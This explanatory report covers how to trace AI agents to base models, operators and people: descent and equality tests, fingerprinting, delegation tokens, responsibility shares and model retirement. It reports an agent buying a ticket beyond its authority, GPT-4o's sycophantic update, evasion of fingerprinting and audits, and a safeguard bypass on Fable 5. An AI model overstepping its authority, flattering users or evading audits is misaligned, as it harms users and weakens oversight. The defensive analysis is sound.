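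$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.48}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 6.3.$$

Luck would produce a gap this large in the candidate's favour less than once in a billion tests.

This formula assumes that the 620 and the 480 come from separate sets of prompts, but the tester used the same prompts for both. A better calculation looks only at the prompts on which exactly one of the two models matched the suspect. If the candidate alone matched on $b$ prompts and the control alone on $c$, then $b - c = 140$ and

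$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

If the control matched only where the candidate also did, then $b = 140$, $c = 0$ and $z \approx 11.8$. If their matches overlapped as little as possible, then $b = 520$, $c = 380$ and $z \approx 4.7$. The evidence is strong in both cases, but the overlap could decide a closer result. The test by Nikolić and colleagues uses only the two shares and the number of prompts, so it can't account for the overlap.

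Testing many candidates also raises the risk of a false match. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk per comparison and tests ten unrelated candidates has about a 40% chance of at least one false match if the comparisons are independent ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Nikolić and colleagues therefore take the model that agrees most with the suspect and require it to beat all the others under the stricter Holm–Bonferroni correction. Each comparison yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. With $m$ comparisons, the smallest p-value must be no more than $0.05/m$, the next no more than $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. A gap of six standard errors easily meets this standard.

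Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of the test's declared parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent–child pairs that it found.

| Size of models | Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 billion parameters | 1,000 | 99% | 86% |
| 1–4 billion parameters | 2,000 | 98% | 89% |
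| Under 1 billion | 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| Under 1 billion | 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

With more prompts, the test finds more descendants but also produces slightly more false positives, because it begins to detect small similarities that have other causes. Statistical correction reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't prevent these false positives, because the similarities are real. Precision also depends on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller, more varied ones.

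Agreement also doesn't show how two models are related. The Google and Writer models that shared almost all their wrong answers may well be related, but either could have come first, or both could have come from a third model.

### Testing through a harness

An agent's harness makes the test harder because it surrounds the tester's prompt with a system prompt and chat formatting. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured the effect of formatting by repeating the test of Nikolić and colleagues on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their score was the probability that a related pair of models gets a higher result than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.988 when every model received bare prompts, but only 0.556 when each received its recommended format.

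One method, Stemma, uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong in an unusual way. On each question, the source gives the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, favors that answer by a clear margin, and answers differently from an unrelated model. In one example, a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the source's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so for 10.

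Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. In a second experiment, which varied the system prompts, assigned roles and retrieved documents, it recognised 93.5% at the same setting. These figures come from the method's inventors, who did not test it against a supplier trying to avoid detection.

Even a 1% error rate is a problem in a large search. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which 20 are descendants. At the first of these rates, Stemma would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than a third of the models it flagged would not be descendants. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing attribution or enforcement on a score alone.

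### Testing whether a service runs the model it advertises

A company that rents a Llama model from a hosting service may only want to know whether it is getting that model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test this by collecting about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character.

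Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match at 12, and a reply from the trusted copy matches a reply from the service at 9. The distance between the two models is $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. If the service ran the same model in the same way, the distance would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues repeat the calculation many times on data with no real difference to see how large a distance can arise by chance.

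At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time in the median case. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every substitution of one model for another, except within the Llama family. There it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from the 70B version 75% of the time, and Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B 76% of the time.

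Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression or incorrect settings can also change outputs, so the differences don't prove that any service had substituted another model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no supplier saw the results before publication.

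Testing whether two models are equal is much stricter than testing whether one descends from the other. Even one pass of light fine-tuning made a model detectably different more than half the time, so a fine-tuned model should fail an equality test against its parent but pass a descent test.

Passing an equality test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass applies only to the outputs tested and doesn't prove that a reseller always supplies the right model. The study found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed statistically from the official versions.

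### Recognising a model by its actions

Someone who encounters an agent in use may be unable to send it test questions. A website owner, for instance, mainly sees clicks, scrolling and typing. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) shows that such actions can be enough to identify the model. A script on the page recorded the actions of browser agents, and a classifier predicted which of 14 models each agent ran on. Its best score was 96% on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives each model equal weight.

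Coding agents also leave recognisable patterns. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes LIDAR, a method that identifies the model from how an agent solves specially designed programming tasks. Its developers tried it on 36 models in two harnesses. Another method, AgentTrace, involves having an agent copy ambiguous text into a tool call and observing how the agent repairs the resulting errors.

Such classifiers generally need examples of each model in advance, preferably running in the same harness. Suppliers can try to fool them. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a study in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Attackers can also use these classifiers to learn which model an agent runs on and then choose an attack known to work against that model. None of these methods identifies the person or company operating the agent.

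### Comparing weights

If the parent and suspect models are both open-weight, a tester can compare their files directly. One simple way is to write out a weight matrix from each model as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine between the two lists. A cosine of 1 means that the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular change 5% as long as the original list of weights, the cosine between the original and fine-tuned lists is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.999$. Even if the change is as long as the original, the cosine is about 0.71. For two unrelated matrices of 16 million numbers each, scattered independently around zero, it would typically be within 0.001 of zero. The weights can therefore clearly show direct descent even after the outputs have changed a great deal.

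A supplier could hide this trace by reordering a network's internal units, which need not affect its outputs. A careful tester would have to match up the units before comparing them. Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit compares fingerprints of weights. Cisco prefers weights because a supplier trying to conceal a model's origin can easily rewrite its name and description.

### Distillation, routing and heavy retraining

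Each method can fail when a model has several parents, when an agent uses several models, or when later training changes most of the model's behaviour.

| Method | Distilled student | Routing between models | Heavy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | May omit the teacher | May give only a product name | May present the result as a new model |
| Asking the agent | May name the teacher | Answer may vary between requests | May give the new product name |
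| Descent test | May point to the starting model, the teacher or neither | Mostly reflects the model that handles the test prompts | May miss the parent |
| Equality test | Detects a difference from the starting model, but not its cause | Detects a mixture, but not its parts | Detects a difference, but not descent |
| Fingerprint of actions | May confuse student and teacher | May mix several patterns | May need new examples |
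| Weight comparison | Finds the starting model but not the teacher | Needs the weights of every model in use | Often still works |

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models by training Qwen and Llama on text that R1 had generated. Comparing weights should identify Qwen or Llama as a parent but would not reveal R1, which is also a parent under Cisco's definition. To identify R1, a tester would have to rely on DeepSeek's documents or on similarities in the models' outputs.

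With routing, a service chooses a model separately for each request. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 80% of test prompts go to the suspect, which agrees with the candidate parent 62% of the time, and 20% go to another model, which agrees 40% of the time. The overall agreement rate is $0.8 \times 62\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 57.6\%$. If the closest control stays at 48%, this is still well above it, so the test would identify one parent but miss the second model. A router could also send every short test prompt to a cheap model and customers' long tasks to an expensive one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* therefore treats the model family, the exact version, the service and the routing of each request as separate claims that need separate evidence.

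Composer 2 is an example of heavy retraining. According to Cursor, the company continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly code, then updated all the weights with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work, while the model worked in Cursor's own harness. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss a parent model after extensive changes. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues went up to 14 billion, but Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, so neither study's error rates may hold for Composer 2. Comparing the weights would probably have shown whether Composer 2 came from Kimi, but Cursor offers the model only as a service.

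A customer of such a service has to rely mainly on the supplier's word. The travel company could ask its supplier to name the base model, any teachers and any other models that handle requests, and to report changes. It could also save a few hundred replies on the first day and use the equality test each month to compare new replies with them. The test could detect a change that the supplier hadn't reported, but it wouldn't reveal which model the service started with.

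## How can an action be traced to an agent and to a person?

An airline that receives a complaint about the Lisbon ticket needs to know which agent bought it, on whose authority, and through which other agents that authority passed. Identifying the base model would not help, because many unrelated agents may run on the same model. The airline needs different evidence for each question. For example, a signed request can prove that a purchase came from a particular company's agent without identifying the customer. A customer's password can identify the account, but either a person or an agent could have used it.

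### Identifying the agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *IDs for AI Systems* that an identifier should point to an "instance", roughly one user's session with its history. A product name is too coarse, because an attacker may hijack one session while the others work normally. Their ID combines a code for the system with a code for the instance, and links to information such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

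Chan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such links could be used. A user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents at several companies to make the calls. The telephone service logs each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, then use the companies' records to identify the user. They acknowledge that the police could instead trace internet addresses, so IDs might only save time in this case.

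A name is weak evidence if anyone can copy it. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, define a way for a website to check who sent a request:

1. The sender chooses which parts of the request to protect, such as the address and the time, and writes them out in a fixed format.
2. The sender signs this text with a private key and attaches the signature and a list of the protected parts.
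3. The website rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature with the sender's public key.

The check fails if someone has changed a signed part of the message on the way, but it does not detect other changes. The signature covers the body only if the sender includes a hash of it. If the booking agent signed only the address of the airline's payment page, someone in between could change the passenger's name without invalidating the signature. The standard also leaves each application to decide which parts senders must sign and where websites find the keys.

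Few agents offered such proof at the end of 2025. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable User-Agent string, the text that identifies software to a website, along with the internet addresses they use. A website can check a visitor's address against the published ones, and an address is harder to fake than the text. Six products looked like human visitors because they used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses. The Index found no documentation that 21 of the 30 disclose by default that they are AI.

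Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works like a human assistant, and so need not follow the rules websites set for automated crawlers. Even if Perplexity is right about access to pages, an airline investigating a disputed purchase still needs to know whether the customer or the software pressed "buy".

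ChatGPT Agent's signature would identify the product but not the customer, so the airline would still have to ask OpenAI whose session it was.

### Giving each agent less authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside service to verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted the action. The method uses three signed pieces of data, called tokens. A user token identifies the traveller, as in an ordinary login. An agent token describes the agent. The traveller signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

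Their example is also a holiday booking. A user could paste card details into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the agent could still overspend if the model failed to follow that instruction. They recommend leaving the card details with a booking service that enforces the budget itself. A language model can translate the user's wishes into formal rules, as long as the user checks the rules and ordinary software enforces them.

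The travel company could divide authority in this way:

| Who | Permissions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Search, reserve, buy, cancel, change passport details | The card's limit |
| Booking agent | Search and reserve; buy after approval | €500, for one day |
| Flight sub-agent | Search and reserve flights | 30 minutes |
| Hotel sub-agent | Search and reserve hotels | 30 minutes |
| Transfer sub-agent | Search for airport transfers | 30 minutes |

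Each agent's permissions $P$ are a subset of those above it:

$$P_{\text{flight}} \subseteq P_{\text{booking}} \subseteq P_{\text{traveller}}.$$

With these limits, the payment service would have refused to sell the Lisbon ticket to the flight sub-agent, no matter how the sub-agent interpreted "secure the best fare".

The subset rule alone would not have prevented the purchase. A set is a subset of itself, so the booking agent could have passed on all its permissions, including the right to buy. Someone has to decide in advance which permissions it may not pass on. The payment service should also tie the traveller's approval to one named ticket and price, so no agent can reuse it for something else.

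Spending limits raise a further problem. If the booking agent may spend €500 and gives each of its three sub-agents a €500 limit, no sub-agent has more authority than its parent, but together they could spend €1,500. The payment service can prevent this only by charging all their purchases to one budget, so it must be able to identify the sub-agents as part of the same tree.

### Recording the chain

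Many websites use OAuth 2.0, a system that lets one service act on a person's account at another without the person's password. A traveller might use it to let a calendar read bookings from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of agent identity standards, explains that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Companies that use it unchanged often let an agent replay the user's token or give the agent a broad, permanent key.

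Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extend OAuth to cases where one program calls another. They distinguish impersonation, in which the service cannot tell the program from the user, from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity and the token names both. For the flight sub-agent, delegation could work as follows:

1. The traveller logs in and authorises the booking agent. An authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the agent a token that names them both.
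2. When the booking agent starts the flight sub-agent, its harness sends the server this token and another that identifies the sub-agent, and asks for a new token for the airline's sales system.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a token that can have fewer permissions and a shorter life.
4. The airline's system checks the new token before it acts and keeps a copy of the details.

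Suppose the booking agent passes on the right to buy, as it did in the original case. In simplified form, the airline might receive this:

```
{
  "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "aud": "airline-sales",
  "scope": "search reserve buy",
  "act": {
    "sub": "flight-sub-agent-17",
    "act": { "sub": "booking-agent-9" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person the agents act for. The outer "act" (actor) is the agent making the purchase, and the inner one is the agent that passed on the authority. The table compares what an investigator could learn from this record with what they could learn if the agents shared credentials.

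| Question | Each agent has its own token | Sub-agents share the booking agent's token | All agents use the traveller's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent or a person buy the ticket? | An agent | An agent | Unknown |
| Which agent? | The flight sub-agent | Any of the four | Unknown |
| Who gave it the right to buy? | The booking agent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the company cut off one sub-agent? | Yes | No, only all four | No, the traveller must change the login |

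Refused requests can also be evidence. One product with such nested records also logs every exchange that the server denies, according to its documentation, *Delegation & Agent Chains*. An investigator could then see that a sub-agent had tried and failed to get payment access before it succeeded.

The record has gaps even when every agent has its own token. It doesn't contain the words "secure the best fare", so the investigator has to find them in the harness's logs. This is much easier if the logs use the same identifiers as the record. If the company gives every copy of its flight sub-agent the same identifier, the investigator can't tell from the record which copy acted. A stolen credential also identifies the wrong party. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used login details they had found online, and those details identified the rightful owner of the login.

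The older entries in the chain are also only as reliable as the servers that wrote them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Addepalli, 2026) points out that current standards treat earlier actors as "informational only" and provide no cryptographic proof of the path. A faulty or compromised server could leave out the booking agent, and the airline could not tell.

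### When the model or the tools change

If the travel company replaces its hosted model with a fine-tuned one, the booking agent may behave differently under the same name. Services that approved the old version would keep accepting the new one, and an investigator could not tell which version had made a purchase. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) therefore recommends that a fine-tuned system get a new identifier linked to the original's.

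*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) extends this principle to tools. In one example, a company certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. It can now do far more, but its credentials remain valid. Zhou proposes a certificate that contains the model's name and version and a hash of the complete tool list, including each tool's version, code and permissions. Each time the agent requests access, the verifying software recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses access if it differs. A person or organisation then has to authorise the changed agent.

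The check is strongest for open-source tools. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the underlying code without invalidating the certificate. A hosted model is even harder to check. Zhou suggests using special hardware to verify the model, or replaying saved requests on the declared model and comparing the answers.

Suppose an agent secretly uses another model for a share $\epsilon$ of its requests, and a replay of any such request would expose it. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen replays all miss the substitution is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the tester accepts a risk $\alpha$ of being fooled, the largest share that could go unnoticed is

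$$\epsilon = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

With 100 replays and a 5% risk, this is about 3%. The calculation assumes the model gives nearly the same answer each time, but the nine models Zhou tested differed by a factor of 5.8 in how reproducible their answers were.

Zhou leaves memories and preferences out of the hash because they change constantly, and each change would invalidate the certificate. This is practical, but the certificate then misses faults that come from an agent's memory. The "buy first" rule would have changed the booking agent's conduct without changing its certificate. A company that relies on such certificates therefore also needs a dated copy of the memory behind each consequential action.

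Zhou reports that a basic check takes 97 microseconds and that the system detected seven staged attacks without a false alarm. Zhou, a sole author at a company, both designed and tested the system, so the results show that the checks are fast enough to use, but not how well they would withstand an independent attacker.

### Withdrawing authority, and agents without an owner

Suppose the traveller cancels the booking agent's authority while the flight sub-agent is still working. Under token exchange, the sub-agent's token may remain valid. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and that whether a cancellation is passed on depends on the particular system.

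Short token lifetimes limit the damage. If its token lasts one minute, the sub-agent can act for at most a minute after the cancellation, provided it can't obtain another. But the standard does not require the new token to expire with the old one. If the server sets a new lifetime at each exchange, an agent could keep exchanging its token shortly before it expires and continue indefinitely. The server should therefore either ensure that a new token never outlasts the one it came from, or check at each exchange that everyone higher in the chain still has authority.

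Certificates need a similar precaution because the revocation step in Zhou's procedure, as written, looks up only the certificate of the agent that requests access. If the travel company revokes the booking agent's certificate, it must also revoke those of the three sub-agents or have the software check every certificate in the chain. Revoking certificates also doesn't stop the agents from running or cancel the ticket already sold.

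Cancellation depends on someone noticing the problem and having the power to act. An employee of the travel company might set up the refund agent under their own account and then leave. Closing the account may stop refunds without warning, but if the company keeps it open, the records will attribute new refunds to someone who no longer works there. If the agent instead uses a permanent key that names nobody, colleagues may not know whom to ask.

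The company can avoid this by naming itself as the responsible organisation and a current employee as the contact, and by having the agent's authority expire unless the contact renews it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that every agent in a company have at least one person who can answer for its actions. It notes that an identity record can also include managers or the organisation, since the person using an agent may not be fully responsible for it.

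Outside a company, the firm that runs the agent (its deployer) can step in when the user doesn't. *IDs for AI Systems* describes an agent that malfunctions while its user isn't paying attention. Several websites report the same ID to the deployer, which investigates and can shut the agent down. This fails if the deployer ignores the reports or if the user runs the agent on their own computer. An agent that pays for its own server from a cryptocurrency wallet, as Automaton's makers describe, would be even harder to stop. The hosting company could close the server, but it might not know whom to notify, and a copy could be running elsewhere.

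### Standards in October 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has approved token exchange and HTTP message signatures as Proposed Standards, so a developer can already record a delegation and sign a request in a standard format. But as of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service along a chain of delegations trace an agent's authority back to a person.

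Connections between agents have spread faster than such records. Twenty of the 30 products in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, and six support a protocol for communication between agents. In April, the IETF (2026) published a draft on systems that use both protocols. It notes that token exchange has no standard way to preserve and check the path of authority across several exchanges.

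The June version of that draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), has authors from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka. It defines six ways to keep a chain, which differ in how much of it a service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for agents that act for people across organisations. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) adds agent identities and delegation chains to a widely used login system. Nagabhushanaradhya calls it a standard extension, but it is one person's proposal.

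None of these is an approved standard. The two IETF drafts expire in December and November 2026 unless renewed, and the IETF asks readers to cite such documents only as work in progress. The travel company and the airline could agree on one format, but the airline can't expect other companies' agents to use it.

### Privacy, cost and agents that never register

An identifier that helps an airline trace a purchase can also help others track a person across websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. It proposes that a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. South and colleagues also suggest credentials that reveal only what a service needs to know, such as that the agent acts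 for a real person.

These measures would hide the traveller's name from the airline, but someone would still hold it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could steal a deployer's records and that governments could force the deployer to hand them over. The safest policy is to collect identities only where the harm from an untraceable action would be serious. The paper recommends starting with large payments and contact with people, and letting agents without IDs keep some access to services.

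Cost is a concern mainly for small companies. Verification takes little computing time in Zhou's tests, but a company also has to list its components, issue credentials, store logs and train staff to read them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replies that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than lack of technology does, and cites public attitudes to self-driving cars. This argument may hold for the market as a whole, but it doesn't help a small agent builder pay for the work. Free automated tools would help more. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for website owners to obtain security certificates.

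Some people will never register their agents, and scammers have good reason not to. A telephone service or bank can respond by requiring an ID before letting an agent place calls or move money. But an agent can avoid that rule by posing as a person, and six of the Index's products already resemble human visitors. A registered user could also lend an ID to someone else. ID requirements therefore work best where the service already verifies its human customers, as banks do.

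If investigators trust IDs too much, a forged one could also lead them to an innocent user who lacks the expertise to challenge it. Chan and colleagues advise against using an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

### From a trace to shares of responsibility

Hu and colleagues want records that do more than name the parties. They argue that an agent system needs to produce a measure of each party's contribution to a harm, a verifiable history of how the harm came about, and warnings early enough for someone to intervene. They define the contribution of a party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ in a course of events $\tau$ as

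$$\kappa = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}],$$

where $\tau_{-p}$ is the same course of events without $p$'s relevant decisions. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to $\kappa$ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have prevented or compensated for the harm, and all the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the unwanted purchase had a 90% chance of happening. If the travel company had not let the booking agent pass on payment access, the chance would have been zero, so the company's $\kappa$ is 0.9. With a more cautious model, the chance would have been 30%, so the model developer's $\kappa$ is 0.6. If both could have foreseen the harm, their shares must be in the ratio 3 to 2. But the definition allows both 60% and 40%, with nothing left for institutions, and 30% and 20%, with 50% left for them,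 so choosing between these splits requires another rule.

It also fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two companies' agents overload the airline's website at the same moment, and either company's agents alone would have crashed it, the website still crashes when one company is removed. Both companies then have a $\kappa$ of zero, so neither counts as responsible. This could happen often among agents that share a model and react to the same event in the same way.

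Hu and colleagues call $\kappa$ a "theoretical anchor" that nobody can observe directly. Their experiments instead tested whether monitors could predict an agent's failure from the first part of its log. Monitors trained on logs from four sets of agent tasks did this much better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, for instance, a badly aimed search query about a quarter of the way through had a risk score of 0.51. Such early warnings could help a company pause an agent before it does something irreversible.

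Hu and colleagues attribute the badly aimed query to the developer of the agent's search skill, who they say failed to set limits on it. But a warning sign doesn't establish the cause, and the model, the prompt or the website could have been responsible instead. To find out, they would have to rerun the task with only the skill changed, which is one of the methods they recommend for estimating $\kappa$.

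The proposal also has the company list every component and the party that maintains it before an agent goes into service, and has each party record what it knew about the risks. This is its most useful part, and it is much simpler than the formula. In the Lisbon case, the list, the nested token and the harness's logs would identify the instruction, the access that the booking agent passed on and the company that allowed it, without anyone having to estimate a probability.

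## What happens to derived agents when the model is repaired, replaced or withdrawn?

If the travel company traces an unwanted purchase to its hosted base model, it can tighten its own harness, but only the model developer can repair the weights. How soon the repair reaches an agent depends on which model name the agent requests and which company supplies the model. The developer of a hosted model can eventually switch off a faulty version, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model once other people hold copies.

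### Dated names and aliases

A hosted model often has two kinds of name. A dated name refers to one fixed version, or snapshot, and builders call requesting a model by its dated name "pinning". An alias can later be pointed at a different snapshot by the model's developer. In a list posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, the alias "gpt-4o" pointed to "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

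Some aliases often switch to new model snapshots. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes one that follows the current Instant model in ChatGPT, and recommends a different model for production use. OpenAI moved this alias to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026, so any agent using it may have behaved differently that day even if its builder had changed nothing.

Suppose a hosted model turns out to buy things too readily. A repair would typically go like this:

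1. Someone reports the fault, and the developer reproduces it.
2. The developer adds a quick fix outside the weights, such as a new system prompt or a classifier that blocks some requests.
3. The developer retrains the model or returns to an earlier version, then points the alias at the result. Every agent on the alias changes at once.
4. Agents pinned to the faulty snapshot keep the fault until their builders switch.
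5. The developer shuts the faulty snapshot down, and any agent that still requests it stops working.

Pinning an agent to one version of a model protects it from faults introduced in later versions, but any faults in the pinned version can last until that version is shut down. After the shutdown, the agent's purchases still stand, and any rules it saved to memory while a fault was active remain there.

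### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished the next day. Late on 27 April the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it that day. The faulty version was in use for about five days.

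OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before launch, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model.

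OpenAI also didn't announce the change in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. An announcement might not have helped builders much, since OpenAI didn't know about the fault.

Outside ChatGPT, the applications most clearly exposed were those that requested "chatgpt-4o-latest", an alias that OpenAI said pointed to whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT was using. For other models, OpenAI promised access to a pinned version for at least three months after an update, but it excluded this alias, so applications that relied on it could not keep using the earlier version. A month before the incident, Willison (2025) had called the alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. OpenRouter also resold access to it, repeating OpenAI's warning that it was unsuitable for production, so some of these applications depended on OpenAI through another company.

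OpenAI's account of the incident covers only ChatGPT, but the way the alias worked suggests that other applications were also exposed. If they were, Sunday's quick fix probably did not protect them, because OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt and outside applications supply their own.

Most agents that used tools were probably unaffected, because "gpt-4o", the model name that supported tool calls, still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, according to a post in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. The forum list of aliases, which includes other snapshots from June 2025, gives the same target, so "gpt-4o" apparently never moved to the sycophantic version.

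### Retirement on several calendars

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. An active model has no announced end date, a deprecated one has an end date but still works, and a shut-down one no longer accepts requests. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an independent summary, puts the minimum notice at three months for chat models and two weeks for preview models, with less notice if safety or compliance requires it.

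A model can be retired on different dates in different services. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it in custom GPTs (assistants configured inside ChatGPT) until 3 April, and outside developers could still request it after that. The tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 9 March, before their retirement on 31 March. A deployer on Azure who did nothing would have got a different model instead of an error.

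Resellers also set their own dates for withdrawing models. On 3 September 2026, GitHub (2026) gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, 29 days' notice that it would drop four models, including Claude Opus 4.7. It suggested Claude Opus 5 as the replacement, but warned business customers that an administrator might first have to enable it. A company that missed the notice could lose the old model before enabling the new one.

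Builders can lose a harness in the same way. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists Agent Builder, the company's tool for making agents, for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order that day barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

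Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and objected to recalling a widely used product over such a narrow finding. Anthropic had a commercial interest in avoiding a recall. The case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers within hours.

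Products built on Fable 5 lost it just as fast. GitHub (2026) had added the model to Copilot on launch day and suspended it on the day of the order, while Copilot's other Claude models kept working. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, returned an error to anyone who asked for Fable 5 by name and made its automatic routing skip the model. Its notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter with Anthropic" and did not mention a government order. A deployer who relied on that notice could not have judged well how long the suspension might last.

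Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, first in its own products and later through the big cloud platforms. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A coding agent on Fable 5 may therefore run some steps on another model, even if its developer has pinned the model's name. If the agent runs overnight, the notification may go unread.

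OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor because of who had bought the company, not because of a fault in a model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI argued that Elon Musk's companies had broken its terms before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to them.

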